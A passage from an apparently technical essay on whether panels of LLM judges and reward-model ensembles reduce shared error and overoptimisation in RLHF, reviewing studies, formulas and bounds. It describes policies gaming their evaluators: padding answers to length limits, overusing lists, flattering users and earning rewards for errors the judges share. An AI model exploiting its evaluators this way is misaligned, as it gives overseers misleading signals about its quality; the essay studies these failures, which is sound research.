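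Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their measure subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The similarity measure uses the probabilities that models give to each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Similarity rose with capability, even though the researchers compared each model only with models from other developers. If this trend has continued, replacing the panel's members with stronger models would make each member more accurate but reduce the number of effective votes. Both studies rely mostly on multiple-choice questions, so the trend may not hold for moral questions.

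Shared errors also affect which models a judge favours. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. In one example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, the researchers found that judges still favoured models similar to themselves after controlling for accuracy.

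A policy that resembles its judges may therefore earn rewards for the mistakes they have in common, which training would then amplify.

### Beating the average judge and losing to the best

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) strengthened the case for panels. It replaced GPT-4, then the usual judge, with three smaller models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). The panel cost about one-seventh as much and agreed more closely with people. On Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, its chance-corrected agreement with human graders was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots, the panel's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.917 with the human ranking, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4's ranking.

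Kohli describes this as a comparison with the average judge, but Verga and colleagues also reported each member's results. The panel beat its best member on Natural Questions (0.763 to 0.749), TriviaQA (0.906 to 0.902) and Chatbot Arena (0.917 to 0.883), and lost to it on HotpotQA (0.867 to 0.873). Some of these margins are tiny. GPT-4 scored poorly partly because of its instructions, since telling it not to overthink raised its score on Natural Questions to 0.725. In the question-answering tests, judges decided only whether an answer matched a reference, which is very different from making a value judgement.

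A panel can be much more accurate than its average member and still less accurate than its best one. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are right 70% of the time, all independently. The majority is right 86.8% of the time, which is ten points better than the average judge but worse than the best judge alone, because the two weaker judges sometimes outvote the best one. Correlation makes this worse, because when the weaker judges tend to make the same mistakes, they outvote the best judge more often. On Kohli's MNLI items, the panel scored 72.0%, well above the average judge's 67.5% but about the same as the best judge's 71.8%.

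Studies tend to find much less benefit from panels when they compare them with the best single judge rather than the average one. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that groups of three judges had 37% less bias than the average single judge when rating sentiment and 35% less when rating toxicity. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries got 89.61% of verdicts right and the best single judge 89.55%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best model 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong they usually chose the same wrong option, so voting couldn't correct the error.

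A panel with few effective votes can still beat its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations was worth only about 2.6 effective votes but beat every individual judge. The outcome also depends on how much better the best member is than the others, and on whether they are right where it is wrong.

A developer also has to know which judge is best. In Kohli's tests, the best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, and finding this out required the answer key. Without an answer key, a panel at least protects against picking a bad judge. This seems to me the strongest practical argument for using panels on value questions, where a ranking of judges would itself be controversial.

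### Agreement with one another and agreement with people

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, come closer to value judgements than Kohli does. Their main comparison uses 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges rated each answer on three criteria. One of these, task quality, has checkable requirements. The researchers class the other two, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, as subjective. The table gives the average correlation between two raters:

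| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Last figure as share of two people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the subjective criteria, judges agree with one another about as much as people agree with one another, but judges and people agree much less. Random noise alone can't produce this pattern, so the judges seem to share a standard that differs from the one people share. Dividing the judge–person correlation by the geometric mean of the judge–judge and person–person correlations gives a standard estimate of how strongly the average of very many such judges would correlate with the average of very many people. The estimate is about 0.58 for linguistic acceptability, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality.

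Adding judges still helped. Mukherjee and colleagues compared panels of different sizes with a single person, scoring both against the average of the other two people. They report the results as angles, and the correlations given here are the cosines of those angles. On linguistic acceptability, the correlation rises from about 0.25 for one judge to 0.38 for five and, by the researchers' extrapolation, 0.40 for an unlimited panel, compared with 0.43 for the person. On hallucinations, the unlimited panel reaches 0.43 and the person 0.44. On task quality, two judges score higher than the person. The finding that no panel reaches the human level on subjective criteria is therefore rather fragile for hallucinations, since it relies on extrapolating from five judges, though matching one person is a low bar for an unlimited panel.

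Neither subjective criterion is a moral one, and whether an answer contains invented facts is arguably checkable. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) examined moral judgements directly, including questions of justice, virtue and commonsense morality. Most models closely matched the human majority's verdicts, and the most advanced models agreed with one another even more than the human annotators did. But the models differed from people in the moral grounds behind the verdicts. Two evaluators might both condemn reading a partner's messages, one because it betrays trust and the other because it could cause distress. They would disagree if the partner would never find out. The models on a panel could therefore match people on familiar cases but all diverge from them together on the unusual answers that a policy produces during training.

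### Can a better formula remove the shared error?

The effective number of votes describes an average with equal weights, so it doesn't limit what other weightings can achieve. Kohli therefore goes too far in arguing that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent opinion from about two effective votes. Suppose an answer deserves a 6, but two judges reward its length, and one gives it a 7 and the other an 8. Their average is 7.5, but twice the first score minus the second is 6, which removes the shared bias completely. It is difficult, however, to know which part of the scores is bias.

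*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate quality from judges' shared biases by analysing how their scores vary together across many answers. The method distinguishes links between particular judges from hidden factors that influence many of them. Its main version for numerical scores treats the strongest shared factor as quality and the others as confounders, such as a preference for length. It then gives more weight to judges whose scores track the quality factor. In one test, the researchers added an artificial judge that scored answers by length, and the method assigned it mainly to a factor separate from quality.

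Across 12 datasets, with panels of small models, the method usually did better than standard ways of combining scores. The headline figure, a 26.8% reduction in error on UltraFeedback, is relative to majority voting. Plain averaging did much better than voting on that dataset, and the reduction relative to averaging is about 9%. On a dataset of safety preferences, an older method was slightly more accurate (73.5% versus 73.1%). Zhao and colleagues don't compare their method with the best single judge in these tests. They say it needs no correct labels to separate quality from bias, but they tuned its settings on a validation set of 15% of the data.

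The assumption that the judges' strongest shared factor is quality is least secure for value judgements. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, that factor correlated with human ratings at about 0.67 on task quality but only about 0.42 on the two subjective criteria. If the strongest shared factor were a preference for cautious wording, the method could treat caution as quality and give the most cautious judges the most weight. In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, the main version's accuracy fell towards chance when a confounder dominated the scores. A second version, which uses patterns across three groups of judges, stayed accurate, but the researchers used a small validation set to identify the quality factor. They also suggest using a small set of human-rated answers as an anchor.

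*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) uses human ratings from the start to train a small network that sets how much weight each judge gets on each answer. The system uses the probability each judge gives to every possible score, so a judge that puts nearly all its probability on 4 counts differently from one that splits it between 3 and 5. The six judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.78, which makes the panel worth about 1.2 independent votes.

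On ten test conditions, the system's rankings correlated with human ratings at 0.383, compared with 0.304 for equal weighting and an average of 0.341 for the best single judge in each condition. The lead over the best judge was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.088. With six more conditions, the lead averaged 0.039 and became statistically significant, although some conditions share the same data. Learning when to trust each judge therefore seems to bring a modest gain even when most errors are shared.

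Adding a better evaluator could still make the system worse. COMET, a specialised measure of translation quality, correlated with human ratings at 0.433 on its own, but the system scored only 0.162 when the researchers added COMET to the panel. They used human-rated validation examples to find that COMET should be used alone. A developer could run the same check for the question about padded expenses, but human ratings on that question split 60 to 40, so someone would first have to decide how a good evaluator should treat the minority view.

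## Are several reward models harder to exploit than one?

In all these tests, evaluators scored answers that already existed. In training, the policy writes new answers and in effect searches for those the evaluator overrates. An ensemble may help, because its reward models may not all overrate the same answers.

### Why accuracy on a fixed test is not enough

Suppose a reward model scores 99% of a policy's answers perfectly and gives the other 1% far more than they deserve. Only about 2% of random pairs contain an overrated answer, so the reward model looks excellent when tested on random pairs. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to each prompt and the one with the highest score is kept. That answer is an overrated one about 15% of the time when n is 16, 63% when n is 100, and over 99% when n is 500.

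Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained sets of 25 reward models on the same human comparisons of summaries, varying only the random seeds. The largest models matched the human choice 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when picking the best of 16 summaries, two reward models with different pretraining chose the same one only 40% of the time. That could be harmless if several summaries were equally good, but each reward model also overrated its own picks. The winner among 64 summaries scored an average of 2.88 from the reward model that chose it and 2.35 from those with different pretraining.

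Benchmarks don't reliably predict how well a reward model will perform in training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its own test set tracked performance in best-of-n sampling, but concluded that accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for RLHF. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a negative correlation between accuracy on that benchmark and the quality of the trained model, although accuracy on the training prompts was a better predictor. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that average scores also miss errors among the highest-scoring answers, which have more influence on training.

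Policies can also exploit LLM judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies earned very high scores from the small judges used to train them, while their scores from a much larger judge fell. The drop was smaller when the small judges reasoned before scoring.

### Three ways to combine scores

Researchers usually combine the scores r_1 to r_k of an ensemble in one of three ways:

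mean = (r_1 + … + r_k) / k

worst case = min(r_1, …, r_k)

variance-penalised = mean − λ · variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how much disagreement costs. Here are four answers that five reward models might score, with λ at 0.5:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 4.8 from all | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
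| Poor, fools one member | 4, 4, 4, 4, 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Excellent, one member underrates it | 9, 9, 9, 9, 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Poor, fools every member | 9 from all | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The mean ranks the answer that fools one member above the decent answer. The other two rules avoid this, but worst-case scoring also ranks the excellent answer below the decent one. None of the rules helps with the last answer.

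Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to share a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't set. One model might score every answer to a prompt ten points lower than the others do, and its score would always be the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair of answers towards zero.

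Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules come from one formula:

−β · log( average of e^(−r_i/β) ).

This is the expected score if an adversary can shift weight towards the lower scores, subject to a penalty set by β. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. If the possible scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the β of the drift penalty, so that developers don't have to tune λ separately.

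When β is 1, λ is 0.5, as in the table. For the answer that fools one member, the exact formula gives 4.22, but the variance penalty gives 3, which is lower than any member's score. The penalty is too large because four 4s and a 9 are far from normally distributed. With only five members, the estimate of the variance is also typically off by about 71%.

### The experiments of 2023

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) treated the judgements of a 7-billion-parameter reward model as correct. That model labelled pairs of answers, and in one version of the experiment they flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters typically agree only 60–75% of the time. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same labels with different random seeds.

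In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three scoring rules (mean, worst-case and variance-penalised) beat the average single reward model. They improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. As the number of answers grew, quality did not fall under the worst-case and variance-penalised rules, but it eventually fell under the mean when the labels were noisy.

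Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a drift penalty, the two conservative rules beat both the mean and a single reward model, but they reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a drift penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which lowered quality considerably. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold during training under the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. This suggests that the policy was exploiting individual members under the mean.

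These results are encouraging about random labelling mistakes, which don't favour any particular kind of answer. But human raters may consistently prefer flattery, and all five reward models would then learn to reward it.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons to study where useful differences between ensemble members come from. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one into a reward model five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Each ensemble averaged its members' scores. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen answer to one from the starting model.

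| Evaluator | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant's answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The gaps widened in reinforcement learning with a weak drift penalty. With the smallest reward models, the assistant's average score from the larger reward model was −0.35 after training on a single one, 0.04 after training on five with different fine-tuning seeds, and 1.22 after training on five with different pretraining seeds. Doubling the penalty raised these scores to 1.03, 1.50 and 1.75, so a stronger penalty provided much of the benefit of a more varied ensemble. Unlike Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging the reward models' scores usually worked at least as well as the more conservative rules for combining them.

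Even reward models that were pretrained separately all shared some failures. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers in the human comparisons, but about half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. In a second task, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the original. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, perhaps because this avoided getting them wrong.

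Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models in an ensemble give different scores to borderline answers, but can all give similar but wrong scores to answers unlike any in their training data. Training the policy pushes it towards these unfamiliar answers.

### What has changed since

Changing the training seed still adds little variety with newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second one raised the effective number of votes by 0.11. Changing the provider didn't help much either. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56 on a general benchmark and 0.60 on safety preferences.

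A judge from a different model family can still block some exploits. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tested a Llama judge on wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges in training. Most of the answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge did not fool the Llama judge, but some that had fooled the larger Qwen judges did. Exploits that succeed against stronger judges may therefore be more likely to work across model families, which would make a second family less useful as judges improve.

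A single model may also provide some of the protection of an ensemble with less computation. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a reward model with several specialised parts and merged them into one network. During reinforcement learning, the versions that used more of these parts generally led to higher quality than ensembles of four reward models under any of the three rules. They measured quality with a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences, which could have missed errors common to all the models. The policy's quality still declined after its peak.

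*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that when reward models' errors are independent and cancel out on average, the gap between training on the models' average and training on the true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models. Four times as many models therefore halve the gap. The paper leaves systematic bias to future work, which is a serious omission because a bias shared by judges can spread through training. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), training on a majority vote of five judges led a policy to refuse most questions about the capitals of former states, because the judges doubted the same correct answers.

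### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out what averaging does to errors of this kind. In a simple version of their model, judge j gives an answer the score

score_j = q + b_j + c + u_j.

Here q is the answer's real quality, and b_j is how generous judge j is to every answer to this prompt. The shared error c is the same for all judges but varies from answer to answer, and the individual error u_j belongs to judge j alone. Both kinds of error average zero over the answers the policy might write, and they are independent of one another.

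Averaging J judges leaves c untouched and shrinks only the individual errors. The variance of the panel's error is

v = Var(c) + Var(u) / J.

To measure disagreement, subtract the panel's average from each judge's score. Both q and c cancel, because they appear in every score. If the judges are equally generous to the prompt, the average squared difference is

disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(u).

Disagreement among judges reflects only their individual errors, which averaging already reduces. Suppose nine judges have errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.391, as Kohli found on MNLI. The shared part of the variance is 0.391 and the individual part is 0.609. The variance of the panel's error is then 0.391 + 0.609/9 = 0.459, and the disagreement is 0.541. If the nine judges were independent, the variance of the panel's error would fall to 0.111 and the disagreement would rise to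 0.889, so the panel that disagrees more would be more accurate.

This undermines the natural safety measure of discarding every answer on which the judges disagree, because the answers that fool all of them remain.

### How much a search can exploit

Suppose the policy writes K answers and we pick the one with the highest average score. The judges' general tendency to score too high raises all K scores equally, so it doesn't affect which answer we pick, and we can leave it out. The chosen answer is then overrated by its remaining error, z = c + average of u_j, which can't be greater than the largest such error among the K answers.

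Afrin and Shihab assume that large errors are no more common than they would be under a normal distribution with variance v. Formally, the average of e^(tz) is at most e^(t²v/2) for every number t. For positive t, the exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of all K exponentials. Writing E for the average, we get

e^(t · E[max z]) ≤ E[e^(t · max z)] ≤ K · e^(t²v/2).

The first step holds because the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

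E[max z] ≤ (log K)/t + t·v/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 log K / v), which gives the bound:

expected overstatement ≤ √(2 · v · log K).

For K = 16, the natural logarithm is 2.77. The bounds below use the standard deviation of a single judge's error as the unit.

| Panel | v | Bound for K = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.35 |
| Nine judges, correlation 0.391 | 0.459 | 1.59 |
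| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.391 | 0.391 | 1.47 |
| Nine independent judges | 0.111 | 0.78 |

Using nine correlated judges instead of one cuts the bound on overstatement by about a third, and adding more similar judges, however many, barely lowers it further. If the search covers 256 answers instead of 16, the bound for the nine correlated judges rises to 2.26, almost as high as for one judge with 16 answers. The expected loss of real quality, compared with the best of the K answers, can be up to twice the bound.

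The actual overstatement is usually well below the bound, and in Afrin and Shihab's simulations it never exceeded 56% of the bound. They also tested real reward models on answers from two small language models, using another reward model to measure quality. Going from one reward model to four reduced overstatement by 33% and 46%, but reduced the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%. On maths problems with known answers, five reward models together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single ones did. This test was narrow because the policy solved only 3% of the problems, but it didn't rely on another model to judge the answers.

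The bound applies to picking the best of K answers, not to a full training run. Training may lead the policy to produce answers on which errors are larger or more alike, which would raise v. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors satisfy the same assumption at every step. A reward model with rare, enormous errors would violate that assumption even without training.

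### Why a panel cannot detect its own shared error

Suppose three judges score the comforting answer to the grieving user at 8.2, 8.0 and 7.8, and the frank answer at 6.2, 6.0 and 5.8. The comforting answer may be two points better, or the answers may be equally good and all three judges may overrate comfort by two points. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on the scores alone can tell which is true.

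Afrin and Shihab's proof generalises this example. Choose any pattern h that gives each answer a number and averages zero across answers. Add h to the real quality and subtract it from the shared error:

(q + h) + (c − h) = q + c.

Every score stays the same, and so does every average, correlation and measure of disagreement computed from them. More answers or more judges wouldn't help. Zhao and colleagues' method avoids the problem by assuming that shared quality and shared bias leave different patterns in the scores, but a developer can't confirm that assumption from the scores alone.

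The missing information has to come from an anchor outside the panel. If the anchor is itself noisy, however, it creates the appearance of shared error. Suppose it reports q + η, where η is its own error. Subtracting the anchor from judge j's score, and again leaving out general generosity, gives

measured error_j = c + u_j − η.

The anchor's error, η, is subtracted from every judge's measured error, so it looks like an error the judges share. If nine judges have independent errors of variance 1, and the anchor's error also has variance 1, the judges' errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.5, and the panel will appear to have 1.8 effective votes instead of nine. A developer might then discard an excellent panel because of the anchor's error.

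An anchor that shares the judges' bias is more dangerous, because if η equals c, the two cancel and the shared error disappears from the measurement. Something like this may have happened in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. They measured less overoptimisation with their larger reward model, which had learned from the same human comparisons as the ensembles, than with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those comparisons.

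Two anchors can remove the noise. The method measures each judge's error against both anchors, then calculates the covariance between the two sets of measurements. The anchors' own errors cancel on average if they are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. This worked in simulation, but real anchors may not meet these conditions. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as anchors. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, and the measured loss of quality depended on which anchor was used. The method also needs a lot of data. With 80 pairs of maths answers, the guarantee was too loose to be useful, and a precise guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

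### What could serve as an anchor for a value judgement?

The anchor can be the known answer for a maths problem, but for a value judgement the anchor depends on what the judges are supposed to estimate. Coyne's three roles for annotators are a useful guide to this.

If the target is what a community thinks, a random sample of its members is a good anchor. Asking 100 people whether a joke about a religion is acceptable gives a percentage with a standard error of at most five points. A second random sample gives a second anchor, and random selection makes the two sampling errors independent, which is hard to ensure with two AI models. But any mistake that the whole community makes will appear in both samples. If most people rate flattering answers higher, both sets of ratings will favor flattery. Those ratings can be used to predict how the community will rate an answer, but not to decide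 whether the flattering answer is better.

If the judges are meant to extend the designers' judgement, the designers can read some of the answers and give their own considered verdicts. If the public or its representatives have authority over the matter, their decision can set the target. These verdicts and decisions partly define what counts as quality, so when the judges disagree with them, the judges have missed their assigned target but are not necessarily morally wrong.

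An anchor for what is actually right is much harder to find. A stronger AI judge is a weak candidate because the errors of leading models match closely on safety preferences. Tests of particular features are more promising. A developer could take an answer to the question about padded expenses and add only a compliment to the user. On most moral views the compliment doesn't make the advice any better, so a panel that consistently scores the flattering version higher has a shared error. In the proof's terms, the developer has supplied one piece of outside information, that h should not reward compliments. Similar pairs could test the effect of length, cautious wording or the user's apparent politics, but they can't show whether the man should report his colleague or talk to her first.

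The developer has to apply any anchor to answers the policy writes during training, especially the highest-scoring ones. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, people who rated only the starting model's answers would have seen few lists. Rating new answers every few hundred steps would have revealed the policy's growing use of them. A gradual shift towards flattery is harder to catch this way, because the raters may also rate flattering answers highly.

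## Does training on several judges beat training on the best single judge?

A developer can take the reward from language-model judges that different companies built, instead of from an ensemble of reward models. When such judges graded finished answers, panels often beat their average member but lost to their best one. In training, the quality of the resulting policy is what counts, and a few research groups have now trained policies on panels and on single judges.

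### One rubric, five judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric. A judge read the question, the answer and the whole rubric, then gave one overall rating, which GRPO used as the reward. The researchers repeated the training with each of five judges (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, Qwen3-235B-Instruct and gpt-oss-120b). They tested the medical policies on 3,931 English prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark with expert-written rubrics, and the science policies on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions.

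The choice of judge made a large difference. The untrained model scored 0.257 on HealthBench. With identical rubrics, the trained policies scored between 0.296 (Gemini) and 0.339 (GPT-4o-mini), so the best judge produced about twice the improvement of the worst. On GPQA Diamond, the scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.406. Training with some judges also led to padded answers. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97% of answers reached a 4,000-character limit after training, compared with 4% before.

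On HealthBench, training on the average of two judges' ratings did worse than training on the best single judge and no better than training on a typical one. The policy trained on Gemini's ratings scored 0.296, the one trained on DeepSeek's scored 0.338, and the one trained on the average of the two scored 0.307. This last score is below both the mean of the two separate scores (0.317) and the mean for all five single judges (0.321).

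### Weighting by confidence and dropping disputes

Liu and colleagues then added two mechanisms. One gives more weight to confident judges. A rating is a digit from 1 to 5, and before writing it the judge assigns a probability to each digit. If p_j(k) is the probability that judge j gives to rating k, the judge's expected rating, variance and weight are

E_j = Σ k · p_j(k)

Var_j = Σ (k − E_j)² · p_j(k)

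c_j = 1 / (1 + Var_j),

and the reward is the weighted average, divided by 5 to bring it onto a scale that ends at 1:

reward = (1/5) · (Σ c_j · E_j) / (Σ c_j).

The other mechanism drops answers on which the judges are far apart. It applies when

(highest rating − lowest rating) / 4 > τ.

The best medical run used a threshold τ of 0.30, which corresponds to a gap of 1.2 points, and the best science run used 0.40. To drop an answer, the researchers set its reward to the average reward of the remaining answers to the same question, so GRPO neither encourages nor discourages it.

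Suppose judge A puts 90% of its probability on a rating of 4 and 10% on 5, while judge B splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. Judge A's expected rating is 4.1 with a variance of 0.09, so its weight is 0.92. Judge B's is 3.0 with a variance of 1, so its weight is 0.50. The weighted average is 3.71 and the reward is 0.74, compared with 0.71 for a plain average. The disagreement is 1.1/4 = 0.275, just low enough to keep the answer. If judge B's expected rating were 2.5, the method would drop the answer.

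Confidence weighting can't correct a judge that is confidently wrong. In one training example, the question was whether adults may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say no, but the answer said overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave it an expected rating of 4.99, which is possible only if it was almost certain, and a DeepSeek judge gave it 1.96. The disagreement is 0.76, so only the dropping rule keeps GPT-4o-mini's mistake out of the reward.

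### How firm are the gains?

The table shows HealthBench scores with 95% intervals. Because GPT-4o-mini was both the main grader and one of the training judges, Liu and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regrade some of the policies' answers.

| Source of the reward | Main score | Regraded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.296 (0.286–0.307) | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek | 0.338 (0.328–0.349) | 0.332 |
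| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 (0.329–0.349) | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 (0.297–0.317) | – |
| The same pair, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 (0.337–0.357) | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence-weighted | 0.330 (0.320–0.339) | – |
| The same pair, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 (0.353–0.374) | 0.355 |

Combining both mechanisms beat the best single judge by 2.5 points, and its interval lies entirely above those of all five single judges. It also won by 2.3 points under the outside grader. Dropping disputed answers from the plain average gave a much less certain gain. Its interval overlaps those of the best single judges, and it scored below DeepSeek alone under the outside grader.

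The HealthBench intervals come from resampling the test prompts, so they don't include variation between training runs. Some results suggest this variation could be considerable. With Gemini and DeepSeek, on a subset of 1,000 prompts, the score was 0.314 with no answers dropped, 0.273 when the threshold removed about 2% of answers, 0.330 at 5% and 0.301 at 9%. It's hard to see why removing 2% should do so much harm and removing 5% should help. With the stronger pair, lowering the threshold τ from 0.30 to 0.25 cut the score from 0.365 to 0.235 on the half of HealthBench used to choose the threshold.

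The two mechanisms also worked unexpectedly better together than separately for DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini. Confidence weighting alone gave 0.330 and dropping alone gave 0.295, both below either judge on its own. Together they gave 0.364. Liu and colleagues explain this by saying that weighting deals with uncertainty within a judge, while dropping deals with disagreement between judges. That may be right, but the result needs repeating with new training seeds.

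On GPQA Diamond, the researchers did use five seeds, and the combination scored 0.412 against 0.406 for the best single judge. The test half of the benchmark has 99 questions, so the lead is about half a question, and the researchers acknowledge that it isn't statistically significant. When they varied the order of the answer choices across all 198 questions, the combination scored 39.3% against 38.4% for the best single judges, a difference again within the margin of error.

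Tuning can also improve the results from a single judge. On the 1,000-prompt subset, adding a length penalty to GPT-4o-mini's reward raised the policy's score from 0.296 to 0.314, closing nearly half the gap to the best combination's 0.336. Cost is a stronger argument for using two judges. DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini together cost $4.46 per training run, while GPT-4o alone cost $18.42 and produced a policy that scored only 0.335.

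### When one judge beat five

In *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, training with one judge worked better than training with five. In their method, Qwen3-8B writes both the answers and the rubrics for scoring them, and a small separate judge applies the rubrics. A rubric earns a reward if it leads the judge to score the model's recent answers above its older ones. With Qwen3-1.7B as the only judge, the trained model averaged 69.3% across twelve benchmarks. With five small judges, including that one, it averaged between 66.2% and 67.7%, depending on how the researchers combined the scores.

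They suggest that the judges used their scales differently. Suppose one judge scores two answers 0.9 and 0.3, while four others score them 0.5 and 0.6. The averages are 0.58 and 0.54, so the first answer wins even though four of the five judges prefer the second. A judge that spreads its scores widely has more influence on the average, whether or not it is more accurate.

Mismatched scales can't be the whole explanation, though. Majority voting avoids the problem because each judge only picks the better answer, yet it produced a policy that averaged 66.2%, below the 67.3% from averaging the scores. Some of the added judges may have been poor. Of the four, the researchers tested only Qwen3-4B on its own, and it produced a policy that averaged 66.5%.

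Li and colleagues tried single Qwen3 judges of six sizes, and the winning 1.7B judge was the best of the six. The policies trained on single judges averaged from 66.5% to 69.3%, with a mean of 67.9%, while the mean across the five-judge variants was 66.8%. On average, the five-judge variants therefore scored about 2.5 points below the best single judge but only about one point below a typical one. Most of the benchmarks test maths, code, reasoning or knowledge. On AlpacaEval, the only open-ended benchmark, the single judge and the plain average of five judges scored about the same (42.2% and 42.3%), although three of the other five-judge variants fell below 34%.

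The best judge would have been hard to identify in advance. The 4B judge was much better than the 1.7B judge at recognising good answers in RewardBench 2 (61.6% against 46.0%), but training on it produced a worse policy. A developer can find the best single judge for certain only by training with each candidate, which takes far more compute than scoring answers with all of them. Doing worse than the best judge is therefore a weaker argument against using several judges than it seems, but in these experiments plain averaging of the judges' scores usually did worse than the average single judge too.

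If mismatched scales are the problem, a developer could learn how to adjust them. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used ten judges, each with a rubric for one quality, such as truthfulness, creativity or harmlessness. They trained a small network to predict from the ten scores how 14 simulated people, from a child to a chief executive, would rate an answer. The network explained 57.8% of the variation in ratings, compared with 49.8% for the plain average and 35.3% for the best single judge. The best single judge is a weak benchmark, since a judge that scores only one quality can't be expected to predict an overall rating.

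When Sprejer and colleagues distorted the judges' scales, for example by making all the judges more generous, the plain average lost up to 40% of its explanatory power, while the learned combinations held up well. This supports the idea that scales matter. But a language model simulated all 14 people, and the researchers didn't train a policy, so they didn't test the combinations on answers optimised against them. Harmlessness was also among the qualities that contributed least to the predictions, so a policy trained on such a combination might lose little reward for a harmful answer.

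### Labels that two judges share

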